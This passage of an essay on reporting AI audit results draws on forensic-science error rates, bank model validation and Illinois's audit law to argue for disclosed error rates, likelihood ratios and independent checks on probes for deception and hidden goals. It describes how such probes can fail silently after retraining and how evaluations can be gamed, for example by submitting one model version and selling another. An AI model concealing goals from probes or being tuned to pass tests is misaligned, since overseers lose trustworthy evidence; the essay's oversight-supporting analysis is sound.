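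The Miami-Dade researchers thought that 35 of their 42 wrong matches were probably clerical slips. Without these, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1 in 73. PCAST rejected the adjustment because researchers shouldn't remove errors after seeing the results. A clerical slip can also lead to the conviction of an innocent person. AI auditors will be similarly tempted to discount an error when an agent apparently finds the right model but names the wrong one in its final report.

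Older firearms studies had reported far fewer errors, with 2 wrong matches in 10,207 definite conclusions. In those studies, the correct gun was always among the options, so an examiner could succeed by choosing the closest match. In real cases, the correct gun may not be among the options.

PCAST judged fingerprint analysis to be foundationally valid. It judged that firearms analysis did not yet meet that standard, because nobody had repeated the only well-designed study. A later study, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), reported false-match rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases.

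An average error rate can also misrepresent individual examiners. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 wrong matches. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) questions whether such studies can support an error rate for a whole discipline. An AI auditor has more reason to be careful, since a trial may involve only three or four investigators, and the one who did the audit may be the weakest of them.

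### How to count inconclusive answers

Examiners can also answer "inconclusive", and the error rate depends heavily on how researchers count those answers. In the Ames study, examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421 comparisons, wrongly declared a match in 22, and answered "inconclusive" in 735.

| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
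|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% (1 in 66) |
| Include them, but not as errors | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% (1 in 99) |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% (about 1 in 3) |

PCAST leaves inconclusive answers out of error rates because the evidence that reaches a jury usually comes from a definite conclusion. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, called for the same exclusion in a study of handwriting examiners, which would raise its rate of false matches from 3.1% to 3.6%. Kukucka argued that including inconclusive answers without counting them as errors in effect treats them as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, answered that they did not count these answers as correct when they calculated accuracy, and had reported several rates, including the one Kukucka wanted.

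No single rate is enough to describe how well a method performs. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) give the example of a method that always answers "inconclusive" and so never makes an error, but is useless. They recommend publishing the full table of counts, with a row for each true state and a column for each possible answer. In their view, an inconclusive answer is neither correct nor incorrect, but it can be inappropriate if the method's own rules called for a definite one.

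An inconclusive answer can also be evidence. For *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (2023), Guyll, Madon and colleagues had 228 examiners make 1,811 comparisons. They answered "inconclusive" for 6.5% of pairs from the same gun and 35.9% of pairs from different guns. An inconclusive answer therefore favours the defendant, and Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose it.

An unclear score from an AI auditing tool could be evidence for or against a behaviour. If a probe gives an unclear score to 20% of models with a planted behaviour and only 5% of clean ones, an unclear score makes the behaviour more likely. An auditor who reports such scores as "no finding" withholds that evidence from readers.

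### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one claim over another:

likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the claim is true / probability of the result if it is false

odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio

In Guyll and colleagues' study, the ratio for "same gun" after an inconclusive answer is 0.065/0.359, or 0.18, so that answer makes the odds that the cases came from different guns about 5.6 times higher. For a declared match, they estimated a ratio of 177, with a 95% interval from 71 to over 1,000.

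The probe in the earlier clinical example has a ratio of 16. If a reader first puts the chance of the behaviour at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A flag raises the odds to 16 to 9, which is again a 64% chance.

A ratio is easy to state backwards. "A flag is 16 times as likely if the model is deceptive as if it is not" is correct, but "the model is 16 times as likely to be deceptive as not" is wrong unless the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand. Forensic scientists like the ratio because it separates the expert's evidence from the jury's other reasons for suspicion.

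### Approved wordings in the United States and Europe

The US Department of Justice sets the language its examiners may use. A fingerprint examiner can report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. The examiner may not say that a match rules out every other person, claim a zero error rate, or cite the number of past comparisons as a measure of accuracy. These bans cover most of the errors in the hair cases, but an examiner can still declare an identification without giving any number.

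The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' 2015 guideline on evaluative reporting requires experts to consider the findings under at least two competing propositions, usually one from each side. They then report how probable the findings are under each proposition, and leave the court to judge how probable the propositions themselves are.

Both bodies link words to likelihood ratios, the Justice Department for DNA software and the European network more generally:

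| Likelihood ratio | US wording for DNA | European wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | Limited support | Weak support |
| 10 to 100 | Limited support | Moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderate support | Moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Moderate support | Strong support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Strong support | Very strong support |
| Over 1 million | Very strong support | Extremely strong support |

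A ratio of 5,000 is "moderate" on one scale and "strong" on the other, so an auditor who uses either should print the number beside the word.

Few AI audit tools could justify the upper half of this table. With a sensitivity of 80%, a likelihood ratio of at least 100 requires a false-alarm rate of 0.8% or less. To establish that rate by the 3/n rule, an auditor would need to test about 375 independent clean models without a false alarm.

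### Two DNA programs and one sample

A likelihood ratio depends on the assumptions used to calculate it. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a federal criminal case in which two programs analysed the same DNA evidence. Both results supported the proposition that the defendant had not contributed to the sample. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. In the US wording, these results are "limited" and "very strong" support respectively.

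Thompson traced the gap to differences in the programs' models and settings, including the threshold for ignoring weak signals. A DNA test shows signals as peaks on a chart, and the smallest peaks may be noise. Thompson also criticised an ad hoc procedure that TrueAllele used at some locations in the DNA.

Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, put the difference down to the amount of data. Perlin works for Cybergenetics, whose software TrueAllele is. STRmix had ignored every peak below a height of 40 units and used 24 peaks, while TrueAllele had used 210. They reran STRmix with other thresholds:

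| Height threshold | Peaks used | Ratio in the defendant's favour |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data yields more information. Their figures only partly support this, since 54 peaks gave a weaker result than 38. The figures do show that changing a single setting can turn an almost worthless result into an overwhelming one. Nobody knows for certain whose DNA was in the sample, so the case can't show which program was closer to the truth.

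Gaps this wide are not typical. According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, generally agree on mixtures to within a factor of ten. Assumptions matter most when a sample contains very little DNA, as the one in Thompson's case did.

Sound mathematics doesn't remove the need for testing. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) recounts Perlin's argument that TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program, needed no testing because its likelihood-ratio approach could not mathematically implicate the wrong person. PCAST replied that the ratio depends on assumptions about DNA profiles, and that only tests on known samples can show whether those assumptions hold. Defendants have also fought for access to such programs' source code.

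An auditor's choice of layer, pooling width or threshold can matter as much as the height of a DNA peak. The auditor should fix the main setting in advance and report how the result changes under other reasonable settings.

### Objections to PCAST, and its replies

On the day PCAST's report appeared, the Justice Department said the report had overlooked numerous published studies, and that this discredited it as a thorough evaluation. PCAST asked for the missing studies. Twenty-six parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. In December 2016, the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies to offer.

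Prosecutors also worried about what courts would exclude. NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general, understood PCAST to be asking federal judges to refuse several kinds of evidence, overruling precedent if necessary. Some practitioners feared losing convictions if courts excluded bite-mark evidence. PCAST maintained that courts decide admissibility, but said that if a method is invalid, the solution is to develop a valid one.

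Many examiners argued that experience, training and certification could also establish that a method works. Some compared themselves to doctors, who often treat patients without firm evidence. PCAST answered that doctors act with a patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and may rely on hunches, which expert witnesses are not allowed to do. Hair comparison specialists accepted that their error rate was unknown but denied that this made the field less scientific, while PCAST considered the unknown error rate the central problem.

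A committee of fingerprint specialists made a better objection. They supported black-box studies but feared that these would use up the money for research into how examiners reach their answers. That research could eventually make the method objective. PCAST partly agreed. It said that nobody should testify on the basis of a method until studies have established its error rate, but that further black-box studies after that are probably worth less than work on an objective replacement. AI auditors can reasonably take the same position on tools such as NLAs, using them to generate leads while researchers measure how often the tools are wrong.

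### The present rules

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Since an amendment in December 2023, the side that calls an expert has to show that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's requirements. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The last requirement lets a judge exclude an overstated conclusion even if the method is sound. In its note, the committee advises forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty when their method is subjective.

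A proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine output. It would apply when a party offers "machine-generated evidence" without an expert witness, according to the draft quoted in Bexis (2025). The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered such evidence, and the American Bar Association also called the rule redundant. The committee did not advance the proposal. In August 2026, LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference on the draft that autumn.

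ISO 21043, an international standard for forensic science, added parts on analysis, interpretation and reporting in 2025. It distinguishes investigative opinions, which suggest explanations for what an expert has found, from evaluative opinions, which weigh the findings under competing propositions. Many AI audit reports would be better if they made the same distinction. For example, "The model may have been thinking about its grader" is an investigative opinion, and readers should not mistake it for a measured result.

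### Two sentences rewritten

These two overstated sentences are invented, as are the figures in the corrected versions. The first reports a positive finding:

> Our probe confirmed with 95% certainty that the model is deceptive.

The 95% is the probe's specificity, which isn't the chance that a flagged model is deceptive. "Confirmed" implies a second method, and there wasn't one. A disciplined version would be:

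> Our probe flagged this model for deception. In a trial, it flagged 16 of 20 models with planted deception and 3 of 60 without it, so it is about 16 times as likely to flag a model with planted deception as one without it. The trial was small, so the ratio could be as low as 4. Role-play can also set off the probe, and we did not rule it out here.

The lower figure comes from taking the bottom of both 95% intervals, 56% for sensitivity and 86% for specificity (0.56/0.14 = 4). The second sentence reports a null result:

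> Our analysts, who have examined more than 200 models, found that the model has no hidden goals.

The number of past audits says nothing about accuracy, because the analysts rarely learned whether they were right. The sentence also treats not finding a goal as proof that none exists. It could become:

> We searched for hidden goals for ten days and found none. In a blind trial with the same tools and time, our analysts found 11 of 20 planted goals and wrongly reported a goal in 2 of 20 clean models. Finding nothing is therefore about half as likely if the model has a goal like those in the trial as it is if the model has no hidden goal. We consider our result weak evidence that the model has none.

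The ratio is (9/20)/(18/20), or 0.5. A reader who began with a 10% suspicion should still have one of about 5%.

Both corrected versions may be too long for a summary page. "Weak evidence of no hidden goals" is short and accurate, while "no hidden goals found" will lead many readers to assume more than the auditor knows.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

In a trial, the other side can question an expert under oath, call its own expert and ask the judge to exclude the testimony. An AI audit report usually gets none of this scrutiny. The developer can challenge an unfavourable finding but has little reason to challenge a favourable one, and readers who doubt it rarely have access to the model. The two DNA results became a public dispute because both programs had analysed the same evidence, whereas an AI audit often has only one auditor using one set of tools. Auditors therefore have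 to answer in the report the questions an opposing lawyer would ask, such as what else could explain the finding and how often the analyst has been wrong.

Cross-examination also protects less than it appears to. FBI examiners testified about hair matches under oath, in open court, and their errors still went uncorrected for decades. DNA testing exposed the errors by independently checking the matches, and the FBI could measure the problem because the trial transcripts survived. Auditors have no equivalent of DNA testing for hidden goals, but they can keep the raw outputs behind each finding so that someone with a better method can check the finding later.

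PCAST concentrates on false matches because they can send innocent people to prison. But in an AI audit, a missed behaviour may do more harm than a false alarm, so auditors should report the upper bound on misses at least as prominently as the bound on false alarms.

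## Having the method checked, as banks must for their models

Readers of an audit can rarely test the auditor's tools. Banks have a similar problem with the models they use to set loan terms, estimate losses and decide how much capital to hold. The people who build or use these models often gain from a favourable answer, and senior managers can rarely check the mathematics. Bank regulators therefore want banks to validate their models, which means having people with no stake in a model test whether it works and where it fails.

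### The US guidance of 2011

The best-known version of this idea is the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The two agencies described two ways in which a model can cause harm. It can contain errors, or people can misuse a sound model because they misunderstand its assumptions and limits. Validation has three parts:

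- Conceptual soundness is whether the design makes sense. Validators review the model's assumptions, its variables and the evidence for each choice.
- Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as products, clients and markets change, and whether people have started using it for something new. Validators can also compare its results with another model's.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

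Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis that uses data from a period the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a model puts a bank's value at risk (VaR) at $100 million throughout a year, meaning that the bank should lose more than that on only 5% of trading days, or about 12 days out of 250. If losses exceed $100 million on 30 days, the model is understating the risk.

Under the 2011 guidance, banks were expected to review each model at least once a year and keep records detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. If a bank had too little data to test a model properly, its senior managers were expected to know this and compensate, for example by restricting how staff used the model.

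The guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get the model changed. The agencies wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has poor incentives if their bonus depends on the trading desk, lacks competence if they can't follow the mathematics, and lacks influence if the desk can ignore their objections.

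### The London Whale

JPMorgan's trading loss of 2012 shows how a badly flawed model can pass a bank's validation. A JPMorgan task force and a US Senate subcommittee published accounts of the loss in early 2013. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Other traders nicknamed one of the office's staff "the London Whale" because the trades were large enough to move the market.

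In January 2012, these positions pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit for four days. Senior managers raised the limit temporarily while the office hurried to finish a new VaR model. At the end of the month, the new model cut the office's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach, and the office kept adding to its positions.

The specialist who developed the new model had never built a VaR model before. The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. One step should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. Because the sum is twice the average, the error halved every change it affected and made the market look half as volatile. The task force couldn't tell exactly how much this lowered the VaR, partly because it was unclear whether the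 error affected every instrument.

JPMorgan's model review group was formally independent of the office, but it approved the new model without challenging it effectively. According to the task force, the group required only limited back-testing, did not analyse the results well enough and accepted the manual steps on the understanding that the office would automate them. The office had pressed for quick approval, and the task force found some evidence that the group had rushed its review as a result.

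In May, the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. It found the spreadsheet error only after that decision. The positions lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

The faulty model did not cause the loss on its own. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of the year, so managers had plenty of other warnings. But the new model did stop a warning that had just begun.

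An AI auditor could easily do the same. Suppose a probe flags a model, the developer disputes the result, and the auditor retrains the probe, which then clears the model. The new probe may well be better, but because its result is convenient, the auditor should check it more carefully by running both versions on the same cases, where the right answers are already known, and reporting both sets of results.

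### The US guidance in force in December 2026

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the same basic parts of validation, but it is narrower and looser:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
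|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Complex quantitative methods, but not simple arithmetic or rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it |
| Which banks | All that the agencies supervised, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
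| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing in the organisation |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Excluded |
| Departing from the guidance | Could fall short of "supervisory expectations" | Brings no supervisory criticism in itself |

Regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poorly managed models. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model even though it ran on spreadsheets, because it applied statistical theory.

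The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI (systems that produce content or act on their own) from the guidance because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", but other AI models remain covered. If a bank used this field's tools, the guidance would probably cover a probe, which is a statistical classifier, but not an NLA, which writes text and is harder to validate. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) points out that bankers must now sort out many concerns about AI themselves. The OCC's notice, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, including the excluded kinds.

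The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests in the framework that banks classify each use of AI by the consequences of failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. A simple program that can start payments could therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only helps draft internal documents.

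The OCC's framework sets no requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Banks may decide how often to check a system, and how independent the checks should be, based on its potential consequences, how fast it changes and whether its supplier updates it continuously.

### Britain and Canada

British and Canadian regulators have kept AI within their general rules for models. The Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying models and ranking their risk, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the harm from a weak model. Each bank should make a named senior manager responsible for its whole system of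 managing model risk. The statement does not exclude generative AI.

Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline will cover insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning.

The British and Canadian approach suits audit tools better than the American exclusion. People have had less time to find faults in a new tool that changes quickly than in an established one, so the new tool needs more checking.

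### Who should validate an auditor's probe

Auditors who build a probe shouldn't be the only ones to validate it, because they chose the training data and the threshold and may not notice what those choices left out. Each alternative has a drawback. The audited model's developer has the skill and access but benefits if the probe finds nothing. A colleague of the auditor can start quickly but shares the auditor's interest in finishing on time. A second audit firm may be a competitor, or may be lenient if it expects the first firm to validate its tools later. A government institute has better incentives but may not have staff to spare.

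The 2011 guidance offered a workable compromise in which a model's developers and users could do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent party critically reviewed their work and ran further checks. An auditor could likewise run most of the tests, and an outsider could choose new test cases, rerun a sample of the old ones and look for explanations the auditor missed.

The outsider also needs influence, because an auditor with a deadline can ignore someone who can only send comments. To prevent this, the auditor can agree beforehand to print the outsider's objections unedited, or to leave a tool's results out of the summary if the tool fails a particular test.

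Outcomes analysis is the hardest part of bank validation to copy. A bank learns every trading day how much it made or lost, so it can check a VaR model against about 250 outcomes a year. An AI auditor gets no such feedback on hidden goals and has to rely on planted behaviours or transcripts that reviewers can confirm. The audit report should name the validator and who paid them, and state which of these checks they used, what they objected to and what the auditor changed in response.

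### When a validation expires

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare how quickly different kinds of assurance go out of date. Assurance about a company's governance lasts longest, because committees and lines of authority change slowly. Assurance about the systems around the model, such as access controls and logging, goes out of date sooner, and assurance about the model itself soonest, as models and ways of attacking them change. They also cite roughly 110 days between major model releases, which would mean about three new models between annual reviews.

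A probe can fail without any visible error when the model changes. After further training, a model may represent lying along a different direction, and a probe for the old direction would then give low scores to lies. The auditor would see the same clean result as if the model had been honest. Auditors should therefore tie validation to changes as well as dates:

| What changed | What to check again |
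|---|---|
| The model version | Accuracy on a stored set of known cases, using the new version's activations |
| The layer or pooling width | Accuracy and the threshold |
| The kind of text, such as agents' work logs instead of chats | False alarms on honest text of the new kind, and misses on known lies of the new kind |
| The language model that judges the tool's output | A sample of earlier judgements, to see how many change |
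| What researchers know about the tool's weaknesses | Performance on any newly published failure |

For a quick first check, an auditor could keep 100 honest and 100 dishonest transcripts and run them through each new version of the model. If the probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the auditor knows to retrain and revalidate it before relying on a null result. If the AUROC stays at 0.95, the probe still works on those cases but may have become worse at detecting others.

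None of this works unless the auditor can tell when the model has changed. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a developer could submit one version for testing and sell another, since the version that does best in an evaluation may not be the most useful commercially. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. If both the audit report and the product show the identifier, customers can check whether they are using the version the auditor examined.

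### What a second team needs to repeat the work

The 2011 documentation standard, that an outsider should be able to understand the model, is a good minimum for auditors, but repeating an audit takes more detail. A group of government institutes with ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and Kenya, agreed its first guidance for third-party evaluators in 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers which logs to keep and how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings that produce a model's output and the criteria for scoring it.

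For an audit that uses activations, a second team would need:

- the identifier of the model version, its system prompt, safety filters and sampling settings;
- the tool's code, weights, settings and labelled training data;
- every prompt and reply, including those from runs that crashed or that the auditor left out;
- the raw scores or descriptions, before anyone summarised them;
- the instructions to human graders, and the prompt and version of any language model that acted as a judge;
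- a dated list of the settings the auditor tried and abandoned.

Saved activations would also let a second team rerun a probe if the developer deactivates the model, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face breach. At two bytes per number, one of Qwen3-8B's 4,096-number activations takes up about 8 kilobytes, so 50,000 need only about 400 megabytes. Activations from a frontier model would take up more space. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may also want to keep activations private in case they help someone reconstruct the model. The developer could store them on its own computers, with a record that would reveal any later changes.

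What a second team can learn depends on how much of the audit it repeats. Reanalysing the saved outputs could catch an arithmetic mistake like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet. Running the same tool on new prompts tests whether the finding was a fluke. Neither is likely to reveal that the tool measures the wrong thing, so the team should also look for the behaviour with a different method.

### Models and programs with hidden workings

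Banks buy many of their models from companies that won't reveal the code. In 2011, the agencies expected banks to validate these models as they would their own. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology, but still recommends that the bank learn about the model's design, development data and performance, and compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the new expectations for such models streamlined. They may change again, since the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced in November that regulators were still taking comments on broader guidance about suppliers.

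An auditor who uses a ready-made tool is in a similar position. The auditor can measure the tool's performance without knowing how its developers built it, but some faults are hard to find that way. If a program mishandles one input in 10,000, reading the code may be the only practical way to find the fault.

US courts have considered this problem in disputes over DNA programs, whose likelihood ratios can decide a case. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a defendant charged with murder in New Jersey asked to examine the source code of one such program, TrueAllele. Its maker, Cybergenetics, offered an inspection on strict terms, arguing that the code was a trade secret and that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable. The trial judge refused fuller access, but an appeals court reversed that decision and ordered access under a protective order, which limits who can see the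 code and what they can do with it.

The court told judges in such disputes to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts; how specific it is; how to protect the company's property; and anything particular to the case. It also pointed to faults found in other DNA programs, including New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool. An expert who reviewed that tool's code for the defence in a federal case found a function, previously unknown to the defence, that discarded some of the data.

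Other courts have disagreed. A California appeals court overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code in *People v. Chubbs* (2015), because the defence had not shown that it needed the code. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a conviction although the defence had never seen the code. So US courts have not established a general right to inspect such programs. But *Pickett* shows that a judge can protect a trade secret and still let an expert examine it, and a contract between two auditors could do the same.

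### Reasons for withholding an audit method

Confidentiality is harder to manage in an AI audit than in these cases, because the evaluator and the developer can each need information that the other wants to keep private. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem. For example, the evaluator may need a model's activations, and the developer may want to see the test prompts to check that the test was fair. Bucknall and colleagues found that existing arrangements rarely protect the evaluator.

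Trade secrets are a weak reason for an auditor to hide a method from everyone. The auditor can keep its code private and still publish the method's assumptions, error rates and known failures, none of which would let a competitor copy the method. If it won't disclose even its error rates, readers have to rely on its reputation. A developer has a stronger case for protecting its model's weights and architecture, but the auditor can usually still say what kind of access it had.

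Misuse is a better reason to withhold a prompt. If an auditor publishes one that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, attackers can use it too. But readers can judge most such findings without the prompt if they know how many attempts the auditor made, how many succeeded and who judged the answers.

Developers could also tune their models to a test if they know exactly which prompts or measures the auditor will use. They may do this by accident if published prompts end up in training data. The next audit would then give a reassuring result that means little. Auditors therefore have a good reason to keep individual test items secret while they are still using them, but a much weaker reason to hide what kind of tool they used, because readers can't judge a finding without knowing that.

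Secrecy also protects bad methods. An auditor whose probe responds to the word "dishonest" could cite the risk of tuning to avoid showing anyone the probe's training data. Someone independent of both the auditor and the developer should therefore be able to see anything the auditor withholds from the public.

### What the public, the regulator and a second auditor should see

AISI reported that government institutes and industry, in their discussions, had not yet settled what evaluators should share. The Canadian AI Safety Institute gave its answer in July 2026 in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper on the website of ISED, the Canadian government's industry department. The institute recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and disclose, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty,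 and any conflicts of interest.

The paper distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough information to understand the results, without details that would help attackers. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, can receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need detailed findings so that they can fix vulnerabilities.

When evaluators can't release a dangerous dataset, the institute suggests that they describe how they made and validated it, and perhaps add invented examples. For ordinary test sets, it recommends publishing part and withholding the rest. If a later model scores 95% on the published questions and 70% on equally difficult hidden ones, it was probably trained on the published questions or similar ones. The institute says that how much to withhold is an open question, but that only withholding a large share substantially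 reduces the risk, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

The paper has no separate category for a second auditor, who needs more material than the public and often more technical detail than a regulator. The table applies its principles to an audit that uses activations:

| Material | Public | Regulator | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, model version, access, payments and conflicts | In full | In full | In full |
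| How the tool works, what it assumes and how it fails | In full | In full | In full |
| Error rates, with all counts | In full | In full | In full |
| Test prompts | A description and a few examples | Any that it asks for | All, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Successful attacks | The type, and the number of attempts and successes | In full, through a secure channel | Those needed to repeat the finding |
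| The tool's code, weights and training data | A description, and who has checked them | On request | In full, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Raw outputs and saved activations | Counts and a few examples | On request | In full, on the developer's premises if necessary |
| Passages removed from the report | The place and type of each | In full | Those that affect the conclusions |

The law may also limit what an auditor can disclose, or may allow the developer to redact material. Gomez and colleagues list tiered access, clean rooms and limits on time and volume as ways to control what people see. In a clean room, the second auditor works in a secure environment and takes away only approved results.

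Developers are hard to place in the table because they need to know how the model failed, but the more test material they receive, the more easily they can tune the model to it. An auditor can give them the transcripts of failures and withhold the rest of the test set, then later test whether the fix works on prompts the developers haven't seen.

An auditor can also let others check withheld material later. Before testing begins, the auditor uses a standard program to compute a short code, called a hash, from the file of test prompts, then publishes the hash. Changing even one letter would produce a different hash. If a second auditor receives the file a year later and gets the same hash, they know the first auditor did not alter the prompts after seeing the results.

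The public will never see most of this material, but the first auditor can explain in its report what the second auditor did with it. "Independently reviewed" would be too vague. It would be more useful to write, "A second team reran 200 of our 2,000 prompts, chosen at random, and reached the same verdict on 194."

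## What enacted laws require an audit report to say

None of the main laws on AI audits requires an auditor to state how often its tools are wrong. Most require some description of the method, but they differ in how detailed it must be and in what the audited company can remove before anyone else reads it.

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish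 safety frameworks and reports on new models, but not to have an independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on safety frameworks;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
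- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- a list of the people involved in the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts of the people involved;
- "the methodology of the audit" and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The bill's engrossed text, an earlier version that one chamber had passed, has the same wording on audits and redactions.

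The requirement to describe the methodology is five words long. An auditor could meet it with ten pages of detail, or perhaps with "We interviewed 30 employees and reviewed 400 documents." The act doesn't mention assumptions, coverage or error rates. The closest requirement to coverage is to describe the nature of the information reviewed, but an auditor could write "internal test results" without revealing whether they read five results or 5,000.

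The rules on conflicts of interest are stronger. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the report doesn't have to state the fee, how the developer chose the auditor or whether it rejected others. The act also requires disclosure of conflicts for the people involved, so a firm might conclude that it doesn't have to disclose its own past contracts with the developer.

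### Compliance and controls, not the model

An Illinois audit examines whether the company has followed the act. Suppose a developer's framework promises to test every model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. The auditor would check that staff ran the test, that the results reached the people who decide on releases, and that the published summary matches those results. The developer could fully comply even if the test catches only 30% of dangerous abilities.

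The section under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. An auditor who doubts a developer's claim that a model can't help build a weapon may therefore want to test the model. The act doesn't require the auditor to query the model, however. It grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but doesn't mention weights or activations.

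Customers can't tell from the phrase "independently audited under Illinois law" whether outsiders tested the model, so the auditor should state on the first page whether they did.

The developer may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to review materials on the developer's premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies of the evidence can't show it to anyone who later questions the finding. The act doesn't specifically require the report to mention these restrictions, so the auditor should add them to the description of the method.

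### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't define either term. In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are the rules for examining a company's financial statements. They cover the auditor's training and independence, how to plan the work, how much evidence to gather and how to word the opinion. Separate accounting principles govern how the company prepares the statements. A professional body of accountants sets the auditing standards for private companies, and a federal oversight board sets them for listed companies.

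None of these standards includes a method for checking whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The trade association NetChoice made this its main objection to the bill in May 2026. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argues that no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods exist for auditing the safety of frontier models, so developers would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits". NetChoice asked legislators to remove the audit requirement, or at least to commission a study first and delay the audits until these exist. Legislators kept both the requirement and the 2028 date.

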